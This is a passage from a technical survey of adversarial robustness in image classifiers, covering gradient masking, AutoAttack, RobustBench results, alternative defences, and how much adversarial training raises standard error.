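An attack without gradients needs only the network's outputs. It usually searches at random and keeps the changes that help. This is normally less effective than following the gradient, but a misleading gradient doesn't affect it.

An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular defence, and it need not be complicated. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) recommend staying as close as possible to plain gradient steps on the whole defence and putting the effort into the loss, which should always be higher for a stronger attack. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition, because a change can produce a high loss without causing an error, as in Robey's example. They also found that complex defences often depend on only one or two of their parts, so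 the attacker can concentrate on those.

### Signs of gradient masking

Some test results make no sense unless the gradient-based attack has failed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five:

- A one-step attack fools the network more often than a multi-step attack. The multi-step attack has probably become stuck.
- An attack without access to the weights does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker could have used the same method.
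- An attack with no limit on ε doesn't reach 100% success, although it may use any image at all.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random changes per image.
- A larger ε doesn't raise the success rate, even though it only adds to the attacker's options.

These signs can reveal a bad test, but a test that shows none of them may still be bad. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case of masking.

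*RobustBlack* (2024) reports a healthy pattern on four robust ImageNet networks. A strong attack with access to the weights succeeded on 26% to 28% of images, while two attacks without that access succeeded on about 1% or less.

Mądry's MNIST network shows the second sign in a mild form. In Croce and Hein's tests, the best gradient-based attack left it with 90.6% accuracy, but a random search left it with 88.6%. This is consistent with the network's threshold filters, which set the gradient to zero for many pixels. The random search did at least as well as every gradient-based attack on all nine MNIST networks in the study. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, it was clearly weaker than the gradient-based attacks.

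### How the tests sorted the field

Athalye's group examined nine papers from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed white-box robustness without offering a proof. Seven of the defences depended on masked gradients, and the group defeated six of those completely and one partially.

The defences interfered with the gradient in three ways. Some included a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding the colour values. The attackers replaced that step with a smooth approximation, but only when computing the gradient. Others altered the image or the network at random, so the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws. A third kind ran a long optimisation on each image before classifying it, which made the gradient vanish or explode. For these, the attackers rewrote the problem in variables that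 avoided the long computation.

After these attacks, four of the seven defences had 0% accuracy and two had 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55%, though the group argued that this defence's principle offered no protection and that the ideal attack failed only because of flaws in the implementation. Some of the papers had also combined their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone.

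The two remaining papers both used adversarial training. Mądry's network kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 8/255. The other method trained partly on examples made with an earlier network and used one-step attacks to save time. It kept only 15% accuracy at half that ε, so a defence can be weak even without masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues added that Mądry's group had itself checked for all five warning signs.

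By 2020 almost every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether these evaluations were good enough, using thirteen defences from ICLR and two other major conferences. They defeated all thirteen, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a comparable network without the defence. They used known techniques, but chose among them better than the original evaluations had. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences accepted the results, and the other didn't reply.

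Tramèr's group chose the thirteen defences to represent one main idea each, not at random, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period would have failed. Mądry was one of the group's four members, which makes independent tests of his own method more valuable.

Many of the original papers claimed that their defence worked even better when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr's group found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. The added defence can weaken the attack that generates the training examples, so the network learns to resist only weak attacks.

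Tramèr's group concluded that no fixed procedure can replace an attack designed for the specific defence. Language models may eventually do some of this design work. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), models from 2024 and early 2025 cut the accuracy of one exercise defence from 92.7% to 0.2%, but had no effect on some others.

### AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every paper takes time and skill, and authors have little incentive to break their own defence. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, which leaves the user nothing to tune. They proposed it as a minimum test rather than a final one. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool:

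1. Auto-PGD (APGD) with cross-entropy takes 100 steps from one start.
2. APGD with a second loss takes 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, again for nine wrong labels. An image counts as fooled if that change is no larger than ε.
4. Square Attack is a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries to the network and no gradients.

APGD adjusts its step size automatically, so its search is broad at first and becomes more local. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ℓ∞ perturbation set, and checks its progress at fixed points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, APGD halves the step size and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and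 it didn't halve the step size at that check.

The second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), removes the problem with very confident networks. In its simplest form, it is

DLR = −(z_y − z_w) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the correct label, z_w the highest score of any wrong label, and z₁ and z₃ the highest and third-highest scores overall. With scores of 10, 6 and 2, it equals −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5, so the attack still has a gradient to follow. A positive value means that the network's answer is wrong. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at one chosen wrong label.

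Using four attacks helps because each can fail badly on some networks. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under attack at ε of about 8/255. One network is Mądry's, and the others come from *Controlling Neural Level Sets*, *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, and a defence called k-winners-take-all, which sets all but the largest values in each layer to zero.

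| Network | Reported accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 45.8% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Neural level sets | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The robust accuracy of Mądry's network dropped from the 45.8% in the original paper to 44.04%. Croce and Hein give a drop of 3.0 points because they list its reported accuracy as 47.04%. Three attacks that work in different ways produced accuracies within half a point of each other, and adding a fourth lowered the combined result only slightly further. This suggests that the true robust accuracy is not far below 44%, though no one has proved it.

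Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. For 13 networks, the accuracy was more than ten points lower. They also tested randomised defences with a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 draws. Accuracy fell by more than ten points in seven of those nine tests.

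Some of the networks whose robust accuracy fell the most also used a form of adversarial training. *Adversarial Interpolation Training* reported 68.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but AutoAttack reduced this to 36.5%, well below Mądry's network. Training with a strong PGD attack has a good record, but not every method called "adversarial training" does.

AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the current standard tool. Some researchers run a version that takes less compute, so their figures aren't quite comparable. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and cuts the steps from 100 to 40, which raises measured accuracy by about half a point. Researchers also test the attacks themselves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which runs many attacks on the same networks and scores each by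 how close it comes to the best result any of them achieved.

### RobustBench and its leading entries

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack or under any stronger attack that someone has reported. Its maintainers run the test themselves. A new entry needs a public paper and must normally share its weights. The rules exclude three kinds of classifier:

- those whose gradient with respect to the image is zero almost everywhere
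- those that use random numbers when classifying
- those that run an optimisation loop on each image before answering

Croce and colleagues argue that the defences RobustBench excludes often make attacks harder without making the network much more robust, unless they come with a proof of robustness. No standard test works reliably on these defences either. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that excluding them may bias the ranking. The success of adversarial training on RobustBench is therefore partly a result of which defences are allowed to enter, and the ranking can't show that an excluded defence is worse.

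The k-winners-take-all network follows the rules, yet AutoAttack overestimated its robustness. Square Attack had lowered its accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient-based attacks, which is a warning sign. With 30 starts instead of one, Square Attack lowered accuracy further, from 18.5% to 7.4%. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks.

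In early April 2026, the top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which trained a very large network with 300 million extra synthetic images. Mądry's network ranked 79th, and a network with standard training ranked last, with 0.0%.

Another entry added an operation called MeanSparse to the leading network and got a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%. *MeanSparse* (2024) replaces values inside the network that are close to their average with the average, on the theory that attackers exploit these small variations. The operation's output is constant within that range, so its gradient there is zero. An attack that uses an approximate gradient for the operation lowered the entry's accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the same network without MeanSparse.

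Two other add-ons followed the same course:

| Network | AutoAttack accuracy | Accuracy under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling-law network | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| *Robust Principles* network | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| *Fixing Data Augmentation* network | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| The same with a neural ODE block | 71.3% | 64.2% |

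A neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. In all three pairs, the add-on seemed to help under AutoAttack, but the gain disappeared under a better-suited attack. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard likewise lists a MeanSparse network at 42.25%, down from 44.78%. The network it builds on leads the leaderboard with 42.66%.

Papers can still cite outdated figures after such a revision. *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, still names the first MeanSparse network as the most robust, at 75.28%. The current figure is in RobustBench's "best known" column, not its AutoAttack column.

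### Why adversarial training became the default

PGD training became the default defence because it kept most of its claimed robustness when many alternatives did not. Croce and Hein called it one of the few approaches that no one had defeated. Researchers have also attacked Mądry's CIFAR-10 network far more often than most others. When Croce and colleagues wrote, the two best attacks on the Mądry group's public leaderboard differed by only 0.03 points, and the next was 0.04 points behind. After years of attempts, new attacks were exposing almost no additional errors. Still, the network's robust accuracy of 44% means that an attacker succeeds on more than half of the images, so the method did not solve the problem.

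PGD training also changes only the weights, so the finished network takes no more compute to run than a standard one. This makes the network easier to test than many other defences, because a tester can compute exact gradients and get the same answer every time. Random steps or extra processing in a defence make a faulty evaluation more likely.

The method works with any model that has a gradient with respect to its input. RobustBench's entries include transformers and residual networks of many sizes. Other choices in building a classifier don't seem to substitute for adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares many types of image classifier and reports that AutoAttack cuts accuracy to less than 10% for nearly all those not trained for adversarial robustness. The study used a gentler test because AutoAttack left too little difference between the models.

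Shared code and networks have reinforced these advantages. Mądry's group released its code along with its public challenge, and RobustBench offered more than 80 trained networks that a researcher can load with two lines of code. Researchers can test new attacks on these networks and compare new defences with them. But open code doesn't make a defence succeed. All thirteen defences that Tramèr's group defeated had code that was public or available on request.

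The default defence isn't the best choice everywhere. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the most robust network in Croce and Hein's study came from a method that trains for provable robustness. It had 94.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 93.3%, while Mądry's network had 88.5% under AutoAttack.

### Smoothing, purification and detection

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and returns the most common answer. Its main attraction is a proof that if the winning label gets a share p of all possible noisy copies, no change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) in the ℓ2 norm can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, the guaranteed radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

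That is useful against small ℓ2 changes but falls far short of the usual ℓ∞ limit. A CIFAR-10 change that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74. Covering it with σ = 0.25 would require the classifier to give the winning label to all but about two in every trillion noisy copies. With σ = 1, 96% would be enough, but noise that strong hides most of the picture. More noise allows a larger radius but makes ordinary images harder to classify.

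In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that provable defences, including smoothing, could not yet match adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large ε. Smoothing also takes more computation per answer, because a vote over 100 noisy copies of the input requires 100 forward passes, and a useful proof usually needs many more.

Input purification tries to remove the attacker's changes before the classifier sees the image. In principle, it can protect an existing classifier without retraining it. The early versions did badly in attacks that took the purifier into account, and several of the defences that Athalye's group defeated worked this way. ME-Net, a later example, deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. The table compares it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with Mądry's method and with a small network trained for provable robustness:

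| Defence | Standard accuracy | Claimed robust accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's PGD training | 87.1% | 45.8% | 44.0% |
| ME-Net | 87.2% | 40.8% | 18.2% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 84.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% |
| Training for provable robustness | 44.7% | 32.2% (proved) | 32.6% |

The networks differ in architecture, so small gaps in the table mean little. ME-Net was much less robust than PGD training and no more accurate on unaltered images. It was also so slow that Croce and Hein tested it on only 1,000 images. Provable training's robustness is known almost exactly, since the figures from proof and attack differ by only 0.4 points, but it got more than half of the unaltered images wrong. These results don't show how well newer purifiers work, especially those built on image-generating models. Such purifiers can need many passes through a second network for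 each image, and RobustBench's rules exclude those that run an optimisation loop.

Detection adds a test that rejects suspicious images without changing the classifier, so the harm to ordinary inputs comes from false alarms. Suppose one image in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Of 100,000 images, it flags 90 adversarial ones and 4,995 ordinary ones, so more than 98% of its alarms are false. The system also needs a way to handle rejected images, which is hard for a car that must decide at once.

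A detector usually adds little running time, but an attacker who knows about it can try to fool both the detector and the classifier. Tramèr's group found that one general approach worked against many detectors. The attacker alters an image until the values inside the network resemble those of an ordinary image from another class, which leaves little difference to detect.

### Other kinds of change, and use outside research

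Adversarial training protects mainly against the changes used in training, as Sharma and Chen's attack on the MNIST network showed. More recent networks have the same weakness. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" averaging 23.5 points for ten leading CIFAR-10 networks, presumably the accuracy they lose when the attacker can choose among several norms.

Many changes in the physical world, such as a sticker on a road sign or a new camera angle, also fall outside the usual perturbation set. Croce and colleagues say that a good RobustBench score doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

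Adversarial training helps somewhat outside the perturbation set. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on images with common defects such as blur and noise, and adversarially trained networks, especially those trained with ℓ2 changes, tended to do considerably better than standard ones. But these defects are accidental, and an attacker who looks for the worst possible sticker or camera angle poses a harder problem.

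The same study found that most ℓ∞-trained networks were underconfident, giving their answers lower probabilities than their accuracy justified. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21%, compared with 4% for a standard network. Rescaling the scores after training closed much of the gap, but not all. The networks were also worse at recognising that an image belonged to none of their classes.

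All of this evidence comes from research. RobustBench counts networks from papers, not systems in use, so it can't show how many companies train their products this way. A firm that rarely faces attackers may reasonably prefer a standard network, or may rely on access controls and human checks. *VanillaBench* argues that the decision should depend heavily on how much standard accuracy the network loses, but it doesn't measure what firms do. A loss of two points might be acceptable in exchange for protection, while a loss of ten could make the network unusable.

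## Measuring the increase in standard error

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network with and without adversarial examples, and most discussions of the cost in standard error start from that pair. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, put the figures side by side:

| | Standard training | PGD training at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
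| Standard accuracy, test images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy, test images | 3.5% | 45.8% |
| Standard accuracy, training images | 100% | 100% |

Standard error rises by 7.9 points, from 4.8% to 12.7%, which means 790 more mistakes on 10,000 test images, for a total 2.6 times as high. It helps to give both error rates, because "eight points" sounds much milder than "2.6 times".

Both networks classify every training image correctly, so the increase in standard error appears only on new images. The standard network's robust accuracy of 3.5% is less certain than the other figures. In a later paper, Raghunathan and colleagues give it as 0.8%, which would raise the gain in robust accuracy from 42.3 points to 45.0.

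### A fair comparison

The cost is a difference between two networks, so a weak baseline makes it look small. A fair comparison changes only the training attack:

1. Use the same architecture, including the same width. By Mądry's figures, the narrow version of the network lost about 13 points of standard accuracy and the wide version 7.9.
2. Train both networks on the same images, including any extra or synthetic ones.
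3. Apply the same ordinary image changes, such as shifts and flips.
4. Spend the same effort on tuning. The best weight decay and number of epochs may differ between the two, so try equally many settings for each. Choose the standard network by its standard error on validation images and the other by its robust error.
5. State the norm and ε, and attack both networks with the same strong test.
6. Repeat both runs with several random seeds, since chance alone can hide a cost of a point or less.

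Tuning can even change whether adversarial training raises or lowers standard error. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues reported that adversarial training at ε = 0.3 lowered standard accuracy on MNIST from 99.3% to 97.4%. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered standard error on the same dataset, as Goodfellow's group had. Raghunathan's group attributed the disagreement to their own choice of starting weights, which made the network easier to train.

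### Cost against ε

Tsipras's group also trained a narrow residual network on CIFAR-10 at several values of ε. The last two columns give accuracy under attack at the ε in that row:

| Limit in training | Standard accuracy | Cost in points | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy after standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | – | – | – |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 89.6% | 2.6 | 69.9% | 1.0% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 86.5% | 5.7 | 57.8% | 0.1% |
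| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.6% | 12.6 | 41.9% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2, 20/255 | 91.8% | 0.4 | 84.7% | 45.6% |
| ℓ2, 80/255 | 88.4% | 3.8 | 68.7% | 8.8% |
| ℓ2, 320/255 | 75.8% | 16.4 | 39.8% | 3.3% |

Under the ℓ∞ limit, the increase in standard error slightly more than doubles each time ε doubles. Training with the smallest ℓ2 limit raises robust accuracy by 39 points and lowers standard accuracy by less than half a point. A reported increase in standard error from adversarial training therefore means little without the norm and ε.

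With perturbations of up to 8/255, adversarial training lowered this narrow network's standard accuracy by 12.6 percentage points, compared with 7.9 for Mądry's wide network. But standard error grew by a factor of 2.6 in both cases, because the narrow network made more mistakes even without adversarial training.

Tsipras and colleagues tested whether standard accuracy fell because the network was trained only on altered images. When they left half of each batch unaltered, standard accuracy at 8/255 rose from 79.6% to 84.7%, still 7.5 points below the standard network's, and robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%.

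The drop in standard accuracy can be larger on ImageNet. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained several architectures with an ℓ2 limit of 3. For three of them, standard accuracy fell from 73.7% to 56.8%, from 65.3% to 50.1% and from 61.0% to 41.0%.

### The best model as the baseline

Someone choosing a classifier for a product can consider different architectures. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy in *VanillaBench* is 99.5%, and compared with that, Mądry's network loses 12.2 points instead of 7.9. The larger figure measures how much ordinary accuracy they give up by choosing the robust network, but part of it comes from newer architectures and pretraining on other images rather than from adversarial training.

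*VanillaBench* makes such comparisons for 186 models from RobustBench. These are its mean gaps in standard accuracy, in percentage points:

| RobustBench ranking | Models | Gap to best model | Gap to median model | Gap to same architecture, exact matches only | Ten most robust models, gap to best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.9 (41 models) | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 4.0 (9 models) | 5.7 |
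| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 14.0 (10 models) | 21.2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 (30 models) | 13.1 |

"Best" and "median" refer to published leaderboards of ordinary classifiers. The two baselines give very different results on ImageNet, because its leaderboard ranges from 38.1% to 91.0% and includes models trained on only a few examples per class.

The exact-match column comes closest to measuring how much adversarial training itself raises standard error. Its CIFAR-10 figure of 7.9 points happens to equal the increase for Madry's network, but the increases for single models in that group ranged from 2.2 to 15.8 points.

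On all four rankings, the ten most robust models are closer in standard error to the best ordinary model than the average entry is. Many of them use very large networks or extra training images, which lower both standard and robust error. The ten models' standard error is about 5 points higher than the median ordinary model's on both CIFAR-10 rankings, 15.1 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 4.6 points higher on ImageNet.

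Newer robust models also have lower standard error. The ImageNet entries from 2019 averaged 62.6% standard accuracy, 25 points below the best ordinary model up to that year. Those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, which left a gap of 13.7 points. On CIFAR-10 the gap fell from 14.9 points in 2020 to 6.3 in 2023, then rose to 8.1 in 2024.

### How far to trust these gaps

Niklas Bunzel compiled *VanillaBench* alone and took the baselines from published papers and model collections instead of retraining them. An early version of his table listed the wrong accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-18, which made one robust model look 21 points better than its baseline. He has corrected that entry.

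Of the 184 architecture matches, 94 are proxies, meaning that Bunzel used a related architecture because nobody had published the standard accuracy of the original. One of these substitutions looks like an error. The study puts the top CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% standard accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, the same figure the study gives for that proxy on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WRN-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. Including the proxies raises the mean CIFAR-100 gap from 14.0 to 17.5 points, so the 14.0-point figure from exact matches is safer.

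Even the exact matches are not fair comparisons. About a quarter of the robust models on the two ℓ∞ CIFAR rankings used extra training data, while many of the baselines did not. The ImageNet baselines from one standard collection use its original training settings, although better ones exist. Both differences make the increase in standard error look smaller than it is. All 30 ImageNet matches also count as exact, even though some of the robust networks have modified first layers.

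The leaderboards list 93.57% as the best ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy up to 2018, but Mądry's network had already reached 95.2% with standard training in 2017. The filter for extra data also seems unreliable. CoCa has the best ImageNet score, 91.0%, with or without the filter, even though it learned from a vast collection of captioned images.

Some of the captions contradict the tables. According to one, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% standard accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.5%. According to another, some ℓ2 models match the best ordinary ones, but the closest in the tables is 3.8 points behind. The figures here come from the tables.

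### Which classes lose most

An average cost can hide a much larger loss on particular kinds of image. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared standard and PGD training on a small residual network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. After PGD training, the network's average standard error was 15.5%. They give separate figures for the two hardest classes and the two easiest:

| Class | Standard error, standard training | Standard error, PGD training | Increase in points | Robust error, PGD training |
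|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 66.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 34.3% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 40.8% |

(The text of the paper gives 32.8% for cats after PGD training, but the abstract agrees with the 34.8% in the table.)

The trade-off is worst for cats, whose standard error rises by 23.5 points while their robust error falls by only 17.3 points from 100%. For cars, standard error rises by 4.3 points and robust error falls by 65.7 points.

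Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes hard classes even harder. This is true in percentage points, which matter if every mistake does equal harm. The pattern is less clear in relative terms, since errors grew by a factor of 3.4 on cars and 3.1 on cats. Part of the wider gap between classes may come from the overall increase in mistakes.

To separate the two effects, the group analysed a simple problem in which the average error hardly changes. Each of two classes forms a bell-shaped cloud of points, and one is harder to classify because its points are more spread out. In a one-dimensional version, the easy class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class has mean +2 and standard deviation 2. If the classes are equally common, the threshold with the lowest standard error is −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one.

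If an attacker can move any point by 0.5, the worst case is that every point moves towards the other class, so the defender has to separate clouds centred on −1.5 and +1.5. The best threshold moves closer to the hard class, to −0.08. On unaltered points, the easy class's error falls to 2.8% and the hard class's rises to 14.9%. The average rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%, so nearly all of the effect is to shift errors from the easy class to the hard one. On CIFAR-10, however, even the easiest classes got worse.

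*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also reports this widening, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Every class in CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images, so a shortage of cat images can't be the cause. According to *GF-Score* (2026), robust accuracy can differ by more than 30 points between classes.

*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) compares robust accuracy after adversarial training with standard accuracy after standard training on CIFAR-10. The variance in accuracy between classes was 28 times as large after adversarial training, and the largest gap between classes was five times as large. These figures show how unevenly robustness is spread across classes, but they don't measure the increase in standard error.

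Unbalanced datasets can make the increase in standard error misleadingly small. In the experiments of *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022), adversarial training almost always lowered standard accuracy, but the drop shrank as the classes became more unbalanced. This is probably because the standard and adversarially trained networks both increasingly predicted the more common class regardless of the input, so the training method made little difference.

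Reporting the worst class alongside the average is therefore useful. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) does this for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, which has only 100 test images per class, it averages the worst tenth of the classes instead. With 100 images and an error near 50%, one class's measured error has a standard deviation of 5 points, so which class measures worst depends partly on chance. The study also divides the standard deviation of accuracy across classes by the average accuracy, so a network can't score well by being equally bad at everything.

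### When the cost disappears

Adversarial training doesn't always raise standard error, and the effect depends partly on which changes the attacker may make. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width. For each training image they tried ten random combinations and trained on the worst one.

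| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under the worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| One random rotation and shift per image | 95.1% | 67.7% |
| Worst of ten | 95.0% | 73.9% |

The gain of 0.4 points is only 40 test images, so it is safer to conclude that adversarial training did not increase standard error than that it reduced it. Training with random changes did just as well on unaltered images, which suggests that the variety of the training images helped, rather than the attack. Picking the worst of ten changes did add 6.2 points of robust accuracy over random changes.

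Other researchers use adversarial examples only to improve standard accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) began by confirming the usual loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Training EfficientNet-B3, a medium-sized network, only on PGD examples at 4/255 lowered its standard accuracy from 81.7% to 78.2%.

Xie et al. suspected that batch normalisation contributed to the increase in standard error, because altered and unaltered images produce different statistics. Their method, AdvProp, trains on both kinds of image, with separate batch-normalisation layers for each and all other weights shared. The finished network drops the batch-normalisation layers for altered images.

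AdvProp raised the standard accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a much larger network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. Networks larger than B4 gained at least 0.6 points, and those smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4. AdvProp also improved results on harder test sets, with a 7-point gain on a set of unaltered photographs that other researchers had picked because classifiers get them wrong.

Xie and colleagues, however, designed AdvProp to improve accuracy, not to protect against attackers. They used small limits, between 1/255 and 4/255, and discarded the part of the network fitted to altered images. Their result shows that training on adversarial examples need not reduce ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't show that a network can resist PGD at 8/255 without losing accuracy.

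Adversarial training can lower a network's accuracy on its original task but make it a better starting point for another. Salman and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, with and without adversarial examples, and trained them further on unaltered images from twelve other datasets. The adversarially trained networks reached clearly higher accuracy on eight of the datasets and showed no clear difference on the other four. On CIFAR-100, for example, they reached 89.2%, compared with 86.2% for the networks first trained without adversarial examples.

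The network whose ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 73.7% to 56.8% reached 97.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.1% for its standard counterpart. The best ε was 3 for CIFAR-10 but about 0.3 or less for most of the other datasets, so getting the benefit requires a search for the right ε. The further training used no adversarial examples, so these gains are in standard accuracy only.

### How many attacks make it worthwhile

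For a classifier that someone may attack, the question is whether the mistakes that adversarial training prevents outnumber the ones it adds. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of all inputs and finds a working change whenever PGD would. With Mądry's two networks, the overall error rates in per cent are

standard training: 4.8(1 − q) + 96.5q

adversarial training: 12.7(1 − q) + 54.2q

Adversarial training adds 7.9 points of error on ordinary inputs and removes 42.3 points on attacked ones. The two networks are equal when 7.9(1 − q) = 42.3q, so

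q = 7.9 / (7.9 + 42.3) = 0.157.

The adversarially trained network makes fewer mistakes overall than the standard network only if more than about 16% of inputs are attacks. If 1% of inputs are attacks, it makes about 1,310 mistakes per 10,000 inputs, and the standard network makes about 570. At 30%, it makes about 2,510 and the standard network about 3,230.

The threshold depends on the comparison. It rises to about 21% if the alternative is the best ordinary classifier, which has 99.5% standard accuracy and presumably almost no robustness. For the narrow network that Tsipras's group trained, it is about 4% at ε = 2/255, 9% at 4/255 and 23% at 8/255, if the attacker keeps to the same limit. In Xu's results, it is 6% for pictures of cars and 58% for pictures of cats.

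Few systems see attacks on 16% of their inputs, but the calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake under attack does h times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold becomes

q = 7.9 / (7.9 + 42.3h).

The threshold is 1.8% if an attack does 10 times as much harm as an accidental error (h = 10), and 0.2% if it does 100 times as much (h = 100). A spam filter, for example, may do far more damage by letting one fraudulent message through than by misfiling a newsletter. In other systems, accidental errors are more harmful than attacks. If an attack does only a tenth as much harm as an accidental error, the threshold is 65%.

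The benefit of adversarial training also depends on whether the attacker can choose the image. The 45.8% robust accuracy is an average over images that the attacker didn't pick. An attacker who has to get one particular image past the network fails almost half the time, but one who can use any of five unrelated images succeeds with at least one about 98% of the time, if success on each is independent. With the network's weights, that attacker can also find out in advance which image will work. Against such an attacker, the adversarially trained network is hardly safer than the standard one, and its extra errors on unaltered images bring very little benefit.

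The share of attacks may also depend on the defence. Suppose attackers would target 10% of a standard network's inputs but would not attack an adversarially trained network at all. The standard network would then make mistakes on 14.0% of inputs and the adversarially trained one on 12.7%, so adversarial training would reduce total error even though 10% is well below the 16% threshold. Attackers could instead switch to changes outside the perturbation set. The 42.3-point benefit would then no longer apply, but the 7.9 points of extra error on ordinary inputs would remain.

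## Why standard error rises

Mądry's wide CIFAR-10 network makes more mistakes on new images after adversarial training, even though it still fits every training image. Researchers have blamed a conflict in the data, a model that is too simple, or a shortage of training data. These explanations make different predictions about what would happen with unlimited data:

| Explanation | Assumption | Extra standard error with unlimited data |
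|---|---|---|
| Conflict in the data | The most accurate classifier relies on patterns that the attacker can reverse | Remains, whatever the model |
| Too simple a model | An accurate and robust classifier exists, but the model can't represent it | Remains until the model becomes more flexible |
| Too little data | The model can represent such a classifier, but the training data don't pin it down | Disappears |

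### A conflict in the data

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and d weak features, which are normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

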